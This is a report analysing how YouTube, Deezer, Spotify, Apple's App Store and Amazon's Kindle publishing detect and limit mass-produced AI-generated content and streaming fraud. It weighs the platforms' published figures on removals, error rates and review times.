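Video and music services have more information about uploaders than a search engine has about most websites. They host the uploaders' accounts, record the timing and frequency of uploads, and in many cases pay the uploaders. They can therefore look for links between accounts and trace payments, as well as examine each item.

A single video may reveal very little. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with AI-made presenters, whose reports on wars and politics sometimes included invented events. Any one video could pass for the work of a small news outlet, but researchers could connect the channels because they posted duplicate or nearly identical videos on synchronised schedules. Many uploads also give even a weak detector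 more evidence.

### How Google finds clusters of channels

Researchers at Google have built a system that judges groups of accounts in this way. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe how it works:

1. One component groups channels that the same person or script probably controls, based on technical traces and the timing of their activity.
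2. A classifier looks for signs of mass production in the channels' content, such as repeated scripts.
3. The system selects groups that are both closely related and full of similar synthetic material.
4. Software condenses each channel's video, sound and transcripts into a short text, and a language model judges the channel from that text.
5. The system acts automatically on channels that score above a high threshold, approves those that look clearly legitimate, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

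The language model is a general one, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, that Google adapts to recognise spam. Retraining the whole model for each new kind of spam would cost too much, so the researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers, and correcting every entry in a 4,000-by-4,000 table would mean learning 16 million numbers. LoRA instead builds the correction by multiplying two smaller tables, for example 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together contain only 64,000 numbers. Google can therefore update the system quickly when spammers start using a new video generator. Mathur and colleagues had too few labelled examples from recent generators, such as Sora and Kling, to show how well these updates work.

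In an abstract with the same title, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system shut down 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. They do not name the platform, and Outlook Respawn notes that Google, which owns YouTube, has not confirmed that it is YouTube.

The average cluster had only 2.6 channels. If every cluster had at least two, at least 40% of them had exactly two. The system therefore removed many pairs and other small groups, not just large bot networks. Honest creators also run small groups of channels, such as one in English and one in Spanish.

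Liu, Orten and colleagues also report that automation halved human reviews but saved only about 83 hours. That is 2.3 seconds for each of the 130,000 channels. Either people barely reviewed these channels before automation, or the 83 hours cover much less than six months.

Another abstract of the paper (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026) gives a more plausible saving of over 1,100 hours a week. In the evaluation, the system automatically handled 74% of 16,250 weekly candidate channels, so it saved about five and a half minutes for each channel it handled. This abstract leaves out the removal totals and describes the system as sorting clusters for further action, while the other describes it as terminating them.

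### Three different error rates

Mathur and colleagues tested the language model on several kinds of synthetic video. Precision for approvals is the share of approved cases that were acceptable.

| Type of video | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| AI-made sexual content and slop | Violation | 95% | 68% |
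| AI-made sexual content and slop | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Mass-produced shock and gore | Approval | 72% | 95% |

At 95% precision, one in 20 automatic findings of a violation is wrong. Approvals can be less reliable. In shock and gore, a child safety category, more than a quarter of the cases the model approved should have failed. The researchers do not report what share of the test cases were violations, so precision on a live platform could be higher or lower.

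They also report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. If that rate applied to the 130,000 removed channels, the platform reversed fewer than 1,300 removals, whereas 95% precision would mean about 6,500 mistakes. Both figures could be correct, because requiring channels to belong to a suspicious cluster may prevent some of the language model's mistakes, and the overturn rate doesn't count mistakes that nobody appeals or notices.

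Liu, Tan and Liu report a false positive rate below 0.05%. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag no more than eight channels a week, even if all 16,250 candidates were legitimate. But a 0.05% false positive rate fits with 95% precision only if about 1% of the candidates are spam. That share is hard to believe, because the system had already picked out these channels as suspicious and the platform removed an average of 5,000 channels a week. The false positive rate and the precision figure probably describe different stages of the system. Outsiders can't interpret either figure without knowing who decided which channels were legitimate and whether those people had already seen the system's classifications.

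### Networks that the signals miss

Google's researchers acknowledge that this approach misses some spammers. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues write that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps" and that a network's videos may differ too much for software to group them as duplicates.

SAFE, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner, uses several AI agents to investigate a suspicious group of channels much as a human analyst would. One agent maps the links between channels, another examines their activity, and a third examines their content. A fourth checks the other agents' findings and reaches a verdict. SAFE starts with a group already flagged as suspicious, so it is better suited to investigating a suspected network than to finding an unknown one.

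The agent that examines content also looks for videos that break the "spirit" of a policy without matching a known violation. This could catch new kinds of spam sooner, but creators cannot easily check their videos against an unwritten rule.

Mathur, Zhao and colleagues say that SAFE has shortened investigations in early use, but they give no figures. They plan to measure its accuracy by how often it agrees with human analysts, and its recall by the abusive trends it finds that earlier tools would have missed. The second measure could show that recall had improved, but not how high it was, because nobody would know how many trends SAFE itself had missed.

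### What YouTube removed in public

Outsiders have been able to check some of YouTube's removals. In November 2025 Kapwing, a video-editing software company, listed the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels on YouTube. By early 2026, 16 of them had disappeared or had no videos left, according to Samaa TV. Together, those 16 had more than 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

The 16 large channels averaged about 290 million views each. Google's researchers did not report how many views their 130,000 channels had, so removing the 16 may have spared viewers more spam than removing the 130,000 did. A count of removed accounts is a poor measure of success because many spam channels have hardly any audience.

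Kapwing decided for itself what counted as slop, so its list is not ground truth either. The other 84 channels may include some that YouTube reviewed and found acceptable. Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"* reported that one remaining channel, Bandar Apna Dost, had over 400 videos and estimated advertising revenue of $4.25 million a year. 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times article, reported that YouTube later suspended payments to a channel with the same estimated revenue, presumably this one.

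Some critics want YouTube to remove more. One told Fortune (2026) in April that YouTube should not depend on individual researchers to point out channels that could harm children. YouTube replied that these channels were not on YouTube Kids and that it had removed the videos that broke its child safety rules.

### Creators who never show their faces

Other critics say YouTube's campaign hurts legitimate creators. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from people who make videos without appearing in them. They say YouTube's recommendations now favour on-camera presenters, so entirely human-made videos lose viewers. These channels typically combine narration with stock footage or screen recordings, as many AI spam channels do. If YouTube's software treats a visible presenter as a sign of human effort, it will penalise these creators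 however carefully they work.

The complaints do not show how common the problem is. A channel can lose viewers for many reasons, and the creators cannot see why YouTube stopped recommending their videos. YouTube could investigate by comparing human-made faceless channels with similar channels that have presenters, before and after it changed its recommendations.

YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Viewers can judge whether they found a video worthwhile, but they may mark down a human-made video because it resembles AI slop.

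According to 凤凰网, some digital media experts worry that removing clusters could harm legitimate creators who publish a lot. YouTube responded that academic research helps the industry understand the problem but does not reflect all the layers of protection it uses, which it said include strong safeguards for people who use AI tools for legitimate purposes. The statement includes no error rate and leaves unclear whether YouTube uses the system described in Google's paper.

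Mathur and colleagues describe safeguards in that system, including high thresholds, a mechanism against accidental removals and an expiry date for old decisions. They also argue that targeting groups of channels protects individuals who are experimenting with AI. This protects someone with two or three channels less, because a cluster can qualify when only "a certain percentage" of its channels show synthetic patterns. They do not disclose the percentage. Depending on how the platform applies the rule, an ordinary channel could be at risk because of its owner's other channels.

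### Deezer's count of AI music

Music services have published much longer series of figures. In January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer introduced a detector for the usually inaudible traces that AI music generators leave in their output. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that daily uploads of fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10,000 that month to almost 75,000 in April 2026. By June they reached 90,000, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

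The table adds counts from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), Music Business Worldwide, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
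|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |

Uploads of other music changed little, so almost all the growth came from AI tracks. The Next Web reports that AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads in June, but Deezer's own notes give this figure only for peak days. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) again gave a figure of nearly 90,000 a day. Either growth had slowed or Deezer had repeated its summer figure.

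Wendel also reports that Deezer detected 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026 and stopped recommending them. The daily counts add up to less. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and even 90,000 a day for the next eight months would bring the total to only about 35 million. The rest may be older music that Deezer also scanned.

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At the April upload rate, that would mean fewer than ten false flags a day. These are the company's own figures, and the detector may miss more tracks from generators it has not encountered. Listeners can't easily check its results, because 97% of people in a survey for Deezer could not tell two AI songs from a human one. Apple Music executives say that more than a third of the service's uploads are fully AI-generated, which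 offers some support for Deezer's count.

### Fraudulent streams

Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that someone had used bots or similar methods to inflate the play counts. That is a share of streams, not tracks, and most AI tracks uploaded to Deezer are never played. For example, if a service has 100 AI tracks, and bots play one of them 85 times while listeners play 15 others once each, then 85% of the streams are fraudulent but only 1% of the tracks are involved in fraud.

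Most streaming fraud on Deezer involves music that is not fully AI-generated. Fully AI-generated tracks receive 1–3% of all streams, so if 85% of those streams are fraudulent, fraud on these tracks makes up about 0.9–2.6% of all streams. Deezer found that 8% of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent. Roughly 70–90% of the fraudulent streams therefore went to other music, and a service that looked for fraud only on AI tracks would miss most of it.

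The upload count and the 85% both depend on Deezer's own AI detector. The 85% also depends on Deezer's fraud detection, which examines both listeners' behaviour and suspicious content, according to *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025). If the fraud software treats signs of AI as suspicious, it will find more fraud on AI tracks partly because of how it was built. Deezer has not said whether the software does this.

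### Removing the reward

Spammers upload music and videos mainly because services pay for plays and views. A student who makes AI videos told Michigan Public (2025) that he had earned $9,000 from YouTube in one month, more than the kind of job he expected after graduating would pay in a year. He spends an hour or two on each video, and other channels publish far more videos than he does.

Music services typically divide a fixed pot of money according to play counts, so fake plays take money from other musicians. Suppose a pot of €1 million covers 100 million genuine plays, or one cent each. If bots add two million plays, their operator collects about €19,600, and the other musicians together receive that much less. If the service detects the fake plays and doesn't count them, the operator earns nothing from them, even if the songs stay online.

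In the largest known case, a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, pleaded guilty in 2026 to fraud involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, which bots had streamed billions of times. The scheme earned more than $8 million, according to the law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026). AI makes such fraud harder to notice by supplying so many songs that no single one stands out. A service may see the pattern only when it considers an account's songs, listeners and payments together.

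Withholding recommendations works against people who want real listeners, but it would not have stopped Smith, because his bots did not need a playlist to find the songs. Withholding royalties works against people who create fake listeners, as he did. Deezer does not recommend tracks that it detects as AI-generated, and it does not pay royalties on fraudulent streams. Music In Africa reports that all detected AI tracks lose their royalties, but Deezer's own statements mention only fraudulent streams.

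Deezer also limits how much one listener's account can contribute to royalties. After the first 1,000 streams, plays count at a much lower rate, so a bot that plays songs all day earns its owner little more. Deezer can apply this limit without deciding whether the music is AI-generated or any good, and unlike a cap on uploads, it doesn't restrict how much anyone can publish.

These measures leave the music available to people who want it, and some apparently do. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Many may not have known, since 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. False positives could account for some of the 57%. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, someone with 1,000 human-made songs would have about a 10%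 chance of having at least one wrongly flagged.

The measures have not stopped people from uploading AI music, since daily uploads of it to Deezer rose ninefold while the service was using them. The increase is weak evidence about whether removing the reward deters spammers, because they can upload the same songs to services that still pay. Smith, for example, collected royalties from several platforms. Deezer credits its policy with keeping AI music to 1–3% of streams, but Deezer has no comparison group, and many of the tracks might have found no listeners anyway.

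In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. The second rule makes a detection error more serious. If Deezer wrongly classifies a new musician's song as AI-generated, it stops recommending the song, which makes people less likely to play it, and Deezer may then delete it for going unplayed.

### Spotify's two totals

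Spotify announced in 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. They were not necessarily all AI-generated, since the spam tactics listed in Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* include duplicates and artificially short tracks. The company also says there that large payouts attract spammers, and its annual payments for music grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024.

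In October 2026 Spotify said it had kept more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of its recommendations. *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) gives this as the total for the past year, while *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes it to 2026 alone. Spotify also cited more than 75 million removals but did not say over what period. That figure matches the one from 2025, so it may not include any new removals.

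In *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, Holt (2026) criticised Spotify because the 50 million tracks may still be on the service. If Spotify is confident that a track is spam, it has little reason to keep it. While the track stays up, bots can also inflate its play count unless Spotify detects and discounts the fake plays.

Spotify's policy makes more sense if the company is less sure about many of these tracks. One of its executives said it tags slop and spam, stops recommending them, and deletes only "egregious spam" (Tubefilter, 2026). If Spotify were wrong about 1% of the 50 million tracks, deleting them all would remove 500,000 legitimate ones. Under the current policy, people who already know those songs can still play them.

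Spotify has also begun to judge whether an artist is a real person. It told Fortune (2026) in August that although artists use AI in many ways, the company can help determine whether a profile represents an actual human. Artists who fail this test get an "AI Persona" badge, and Spotify keeps their music out of recommended playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks* (2026). Checking whether an artist is real may be easier than working out how much of a song AI generated, but it doesn't identify spam, since a real person can upload thousands of worthless tracks and an invented band can attract genuine fans.

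### Which mistakes can be undone

When a platform judges accounts in clusters, one mistake can remove many of them at once. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of wrongly removing a legitimate channel. If it judges 1,000 such channels separately, it will remove about ten on average. If it judges them in 40 groups of 25 with the same error rate, the average is still ten, but about two-thirds of the time it removes none, and otherwise it removes at least 25. Someone who loses every channel at once also loses the means to tell followers what happened.

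The software may also be wrong about who owns the channels. Unrelated creators who share an office or an agency might each have to prove that they have nothing to do with the others. They could expect little help from independent appeals bodies, which seldom see the removed content.

A service can correct a payment mistake more easily than it can make up for lost recommendations. It can hold disputed royalties until someone has checked the evidence, then pay them if the plays were genuine. If it has already divided the money among other musicians, it can cover the debt itself or deduct it from a later royalty pool. Late payment can still hurt someone who lives on that income. If a service wrongly stops recommending a song, it can start again, but it can't recover the listeners the song would have gained in the meantime.

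Some harmful material would remain profitable or dangerous even if the platform stopped paying for it. The invented war reports that DFRLab found can mislead viewers whether or not YouTube shares advertising revenue with the channels. Mathur and colleagues describe spammers who make their money by sending viewers to scams on other sites. In those cases the platform has to remove the videos or channels to stop the harm, even though mistaken removals will be harder to undo.

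## App stores: a review queue under a surge of new apps

Video and music services usually let people publish first and act against spam afterwards. Apple checks every app and every update before it appears on the App Store, which in most of the world is the only practical way to install an app on an iPhone. Apple can therefore stop a fraudulent app before it reaches any users. But honest developers have to wait in the same queue, which has received far more submissions since 2025, probably because of AI coding tools.

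### What software does and what reviewers do

Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment for EU regulators, describes how review works:

1. Apple verifies the developer's identity and checks for links to accounts it has already banned.
2. Software examines the app's code, text and images, then installs the app on a device, opens it and tries it out. It looks for signs such as web addresses and keywords from earlier malicious apps.
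3. A human reviewer examines the app's features along with any warnings from the software, then approves the app, rejects it or passes it to a specialist.
4. A developer whose app fails can fix it and resubmit, or appeal to a board of experienced reviewers.
5. Software rescans published apps from time to time, and people decide whether to remove the ones it flags.

Reviewers handle questions that depend on what an app is for. For example, a reviewer will probably object if a calculator asks for microphone access, because it has no obvious need for it. By May 2026 Apple was also using AI to compare apps for similarity and pick out suspicious changes in updates, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). AppleInsider reported that a person still looked at each submission that spring.

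Apple publishes no error rates for its software. It argued in its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) that the question of accuracy does not arise for the tools that screen user reviews, because people make the decisions. It repeated the argument throughout its August 2026 filing, according to PPC Land. However, the 2025 report also counts some user reviews that software removed on its own. Human reviewers can correct false alarms, but they help much less when the software misses something, because they have less reason to look closely at an app that was not flagged.

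### How large the surge is

The most widely quoted figures are estimates by Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm. The table shows them as reported in *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

| Period | New apps in the App Store |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | about 890,000 |
| 2022 (low) | about 420,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 |
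| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 |

Developers released more new apps in 2016, without AI coding tools, than in 2025. But if releases continue at the pace of the first half of 2026, this year's total will easily set a record.

The Information reported 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. News reports often repeat the 84% figure but disagree about what it measures. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* presented this annual increase as a rise within a single quarter. The first quarter of 2025 must have had about 128,000 new apps, which leaves an average of about 157,000 for each of the other three quarters. Compared with that average, the rise was about 50%. Some outlets also described the 84% as growth in submissions, though it counts apps that reached the store. The analytics firm Appfigures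 put the annual rise at 60%, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026).

Submissions far outnumber new apps because they include updates and repeated attempts. Apple's reviewers handled nearly 150,000 submissions a week in 2024 and about 175,000 in 2025. The company put the figure at over 200,000 in spring 2026 and 378,000 in October.

Most analysts attribute the surge to "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI tool writes it. The timing fits, since the coding agents Claude Code and Codex came out in 2025, but the estimates do not show how many of the new apps AI wrote. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also found rapid growth in public code, but cautions that such counts do not establish how much usable software people produced or whether coding agents caused the increase.

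### Waiting times

In May 2026 Apple said that its review process had "seamlessly scaled" to handle the volume. Many developers disagreed. The Next Web had reported in March that developers were waiting seven to 30 days or more, mostly before a reviewer opened the submission. In October several studios anonymously told Mobilegamer.biz that they had waited weeks (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). One had five apps that had been waiting for over a week, though Google's store had approved all five within 24 hours. But a mid-sized studio had noticed no change in reviews of updates to its established game.

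Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that reviews took 1.5 days on average over the previous 12 weeks, and 14 hours for minor updates. It has also said that it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours, but on its *App Review* page for developers it promises 90% in less than 24 hours. It promises only 50% in that time in a confirmation email quoted in *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), a thread on its developer forum.

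Apple's average and the developers' complaints can both be right. Suppose 98% of submissions take one day and the other 2% take 26 days. The average is 0.98 + 0.52 = 1.5 days, yet at 378,000 submissions a week, more than 7,500 would take nearly four weeks. An average of 1.5 days means that at most 5% of reviews could have taken 30 days or longer, but 5% of a week's submissions is still almost 19,000.

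New developers are the most likely to have long waits. Apple now prioritizes updates to existing apps and says some new apps take longer because they need extra scrutiny. A developer whose app fails review and goes back into the queue also waits more than once, but Apple's figures count each submission separately.

Forum complaints show that delays happen but not how common they are, because people whose apps pass in a day seldom post about it. In one thread, *First iOS app still “Waiting for Review” after six days*, a developer got approval after ten days, and others described similar waits. Companies that submit many apps have better data, though only about their own apps. webtoapp.design's *We Published 238 Apps* reports that 74.3% of the company's 245 updates got a first response within 24 hours and 88.2% within 48 hours, which is close to Apple's claim, but that its new apps took longer.

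### Less time for each app

The average wait for Apple's app review was 1.5 days in both spring and October, although weekly submissions had risen from just over 200,000 to 378,000. Reviews therefore seem to have kept pace with the surge.

Extra staff can explain only part of this. Apple had 596 people moderating apps, advertisements and user reviews in mid-2025 and 687 a year later, an increase of 15%. In its 2025 risk assessment, Apple said that just over 500 reviewers handled nearly 150,000 submissions a week. If each spent 40 hours a week reviewing submissions, they had about eight minutes for each one. Even if all 687 moderators had reviewed apps full time in October, they would have had less than four and a half minutes per submission.

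Apple may have hired more reviewers since June, and software may now do some of the work reviewers used to do. The company told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded automation, strengthened abuse detection and limited repeated submissions with the same unresolved faults. But developers can see only how long a review takes, not how thorough it is, so Apple could keep the average wait steady by checking each app less carefully without anyone outside the company knowing.

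Some developers already suspect that software makes more of the decisions. The head of one small studio complained of "seemingly automated rejections based on inaccurate conclusions" and said Apple had flagged games as spam or copies because of generic gameplay or visual style. Either a hurried person or software that compares apps for similarity could easily make that mistake.

### What Apple rejects and removes

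The table combines Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* with 2024 figures from AppleInsider, MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) and 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. The 2023 figures are calculated from 9to5Mac's growth rates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 6.89 million | 7.77 million | 9.10 million |
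| Submissions rejected | 1.76 million | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Share rejected | 25.6% | 24.9% | 23.0% |
| Published apps removed | – | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | – | 26,224 | 26,305 |

The share of rejected submissions fell slightly as the total grew. If AI tools had mainly produced broken apps, that share should have risen. However, it also depends on how strict the reviewers are and on the mix of new apps and updates, and the 2025 figures don't cover the steepest part of the surge.

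Most rejections had little to do with spam. About 65% of rejected submissions broke guidelines on performance, which cover faults such as crashes and unfinished content. Apple rejected 371,000 submissions, or 4% of the total, for being spam, copying other apps or misleading users. It removed only 418 apps already in the store for spam and 279 as copycats. Reviewers may catch nearly all such apps before release, or Apple may seldom check for them afterwards.

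Removals doubled in 2025, but 72,271 of them were part of a clean-up of outdated apps, whose owners had less reason to appeal. Another 90,608 were for fraud. Apple restored 423 apps after appeals, 1.6% of those appealed, and says most of the appeals involved illegality or fraud. PPC Land reports that in the EU, Apple fully or partly reversed 32% of decisions in complaints about removal or reduced visibility during the first half of 2026. The EU figures also cover complaints about users' own reviews, which may explain part of the difference.

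In June 2026 Apple tightened its guidelines against apps that add no value to the store. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, called the change a step in the right direction but not a full solution. Like Google's rule on mass-produced pages, the guidelines apply regardless of how the product was made. The change also makes reviewing harder, because reviewers can see within minutes that an app crashes but may need much longer to decide whether it adds value.

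### Apps that change after approval

A review covers an app as it is that day, but the app can behave differently later. In a "bait-and-switch", a developer submits something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and turns it into a tool for fraud after Apple approves it. Apple blocked or removed 17,000 such apps in 2024 and removed nearly 59,000 in 2025. Either this kind of fraud became much more common or Apple got better at finding it.

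Apple looks for these apps by periodically rescanning the store and searching users' reviews for complaints, so some people will have downloaded an app before Apple finds the problem. PPC Land, citing the EU filing, reports that the apps Apple removed in the first half of 2026 had about 260 million downloads. That total may include many downloads of harmless apps, since about three-quarters of the removals in Apple's EU filing for early 2025 were part of a clean-up of outdated apps.

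Vibe coding apps raise the same problem without any deception. They write and run new programs on request, but Apple's guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. According to The Next Web, Apple blocked updates to two of these apps, Replit and Vibecode, in March 2026. On 30 March it removed a third, called Anything, after months of refusing its updates. Apple said it was enforcing its rule against apps that change their behaviour after review, not targeting vibe coding.

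The rule reflects a limit on what a reviewer can find out. If a reviewer tests an app builder by asking for a shopping list app and gets a harmless one, that is poor evidence about the next program it makes, which might be a copy of a bank's login page. Checking the builder more carefully would help only if its future output resembled what the reviewer tried.

Critics see the policy as outdated. A CNBC column said it put Apple "on the wrong side of history". Google's Android places fewer limits on such code. Apple also has a commercial motive, because programs that users create inside another app could bypass its 15–30% commission on in-app purchases. Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, offered a compromise in which users would preview the generated programs in a web browser. Apple refused, although browsers already run website code that Apple has never reviewed.

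An approved app can also change through updates. Friedman (2026) argues in *The App Store review process needs fixing* that checking minor fixes from long-trusted developers leaves reviewers less time to catch scams. Exempting those developers would free up reviewers but make the developers' accounts more valuable to criminals who could buy or steal them.

### Google Play

Studios that complained about Apple said reviews at Google Play, the main Android app store, were as fast as before. A fast review may miss more, so this doesn't show that Google's checks are better. Google sets no public target for review times and warns that some reviews take seven days or longer, according to Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026).

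Google also makes some developers do part of the checking. Anyone who opened a personal developer account after 13 November 2023 must test each app with at least 12 people before publishing it, which may discourage someone who wants to release hundreds. Apple's main charge to developers is a $99 annual membership fee, which stays the same however many apps they submit.

### Few new users, and little evidence on safety

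The number of new apps has grown much faster than the number of downloads. Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads rose by 3% in 2025 and by 2% in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled in that half-year. Apple's own count shows average weekly downloads up 11% in 2025, still well below the 30% rise in new apps. By Sensor Tower's figures, there were about 280,000 more new apps in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and 345 million more downloads, or roughly 1,200 downloads for each additional app. That average is a poor guide to a typical new app, because a few hits can account for most downloads and new apps can take users from old ones.

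An app can have few users without being spam. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, spent five weeks prototyping a news reader with AI tools and two more preparing it for the App Store. It got 1,300 downloads and earned him about $500. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and got 20,000 downloads. Apple has to review such apps no matter how many people end up downloading them.

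Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, told The New York Times that the risks were "more junk" and a better chance for someone to slip in something harmful. Friedman links to seven reports of scam apps that got through review, five of them from 2026, but a list of known cases cannot show whether such apps have become more common. Apple's totals count only the bad apps it caught, so they could rise because reviewers caught more of them or because developers submitted more.

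## Book sellers, preprint servers and journals: caps, disclosure and bans

Booksellers and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) receive texts that can take hours to read. Some have adopted rules they can enforce without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Amazon limits how many books one account can publish and asks authors to declare AI-generated content. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, rejects certain kinds of paper unless a journal or conference has accepted them. It also requires newcomers to find a sponsor and suspends authors who clearly did not check what a model wrote.

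### Amazon's upload cap

In September 2023 Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, lowered the number of new titles an account could create. The Authors Guild (2023), an American writers' organisation, confirmed with Amazon that the new limit was three a day. Amazon said it had seen no spike in publishing and that the few publishers affected could ask for an exception.

Amazon's cap of three titles a day allowed 1,095 a year, so it hardly inconvenienced honest authors but left plenty of room for spam. Holloway (2026) reports in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that Amazon reduced the limit to ten titles a week in 2025 and, from 21 September 2026, to two per format per week. An author can still publish the same two books in e-book, paperback and hardback.

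The first cap did not stop the growth. New e-books in Amazon's store rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to a working paper described in The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026). The table shows how few accounts could have supplied all 300,000 if each had published as much as the cap allowed.

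| Cap | Introduced | Most e-books from one account in a year | Accounts needed for 300,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three a day | September 2023 | 1,095 | 3,300 |
| Ten a week | 2025 | 520 | 6,900 |
| Two a week | September 2026 | 104 | 34,600 |

Most of the growth could have come from accounts that never reached the limit. Krass mentions in *AI-Assisted Writing* a writer who used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names. The 2023 cap would have let one account publish five times as many, while the current one would allow about half. A man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale was aiming for ten new ones a week, the maximum at the time. A cap per account also depends on Amazon knowing who owns each account, and The Blog Herald reports that it has added identity checks.

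Krass also describes a study of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. According to the detector Pangram, AI had written more than a quarter of the text in 20% of them, but those books made up only 12% of copies sold. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. If the main harm is that so many books compete for the same readers, a cap addresses it directly, whoever wrote them, but it doesn't address a single successful AI book, such as one in the study that sold more than 80,000 copies in a year.

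The tighter cap will also affect some honest publishers. An author who has regained the rights to 30 old novels could have republished them in three weeks under the limit of ten, but now needs 15 weeks. Amazon offered exceptions in 2023, but the short 2026 announcement that Holloway quotes does not mention any.

Kobo, a smaller e-book seller, has no fixed cap and rejects books it considers worthless. It turned down 45% of the titles submitted to its self-publishing service in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026). Kobo's chief executive attributed more than 80% of those rejections to very poor books that were obviously AI-generated, which would be at least 36% of all submissions. Those are Kobo's own judgements. An author whose book it misjudges can't sell that book through Kobo, whereas an author who reaches Amazon's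 cap has to wait a week.

Amazon told Rogelberg that it takes measures to "prevent, detect, and remove" books that break its guidelines, whether or not AI wrote them. The statement included no removal figures.

### A declaration that buyers don't see

Since September 2023 Amazon has also required authors to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations. As Publishers Weekly reported, text a model wrote counts as AI-generated even if the author then edited it substantially. Authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI to refine or check it don't have to declare anything. The rule has apparently not changed since. *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the current page and found the same wording.

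The main objection to self-declaration is that it gives authors a reason to stay silent. They gain nothing by admitting to using AI, and may worry that Amazon will treat the book less favourably if they do. If they say nothing, they are safe unless Amazon can show that a model wrote the first draft, which would require a detector or their working files. When the curl project asked people reporting security flaws whether they had used AI, it got only a handful of honest answers.

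Amazon could reply that a false declaration gives it grounds to act when clear evidence turns up later, such as a chatbot's remark left in a published chapter. It could also argue that authors are more honest because buyers don't see their answers. Readers would learn more from a public label, and Krass quotes a customer who wanted one, but authors would also have a stronger reason to lie.

### What arXiv no longer accepts

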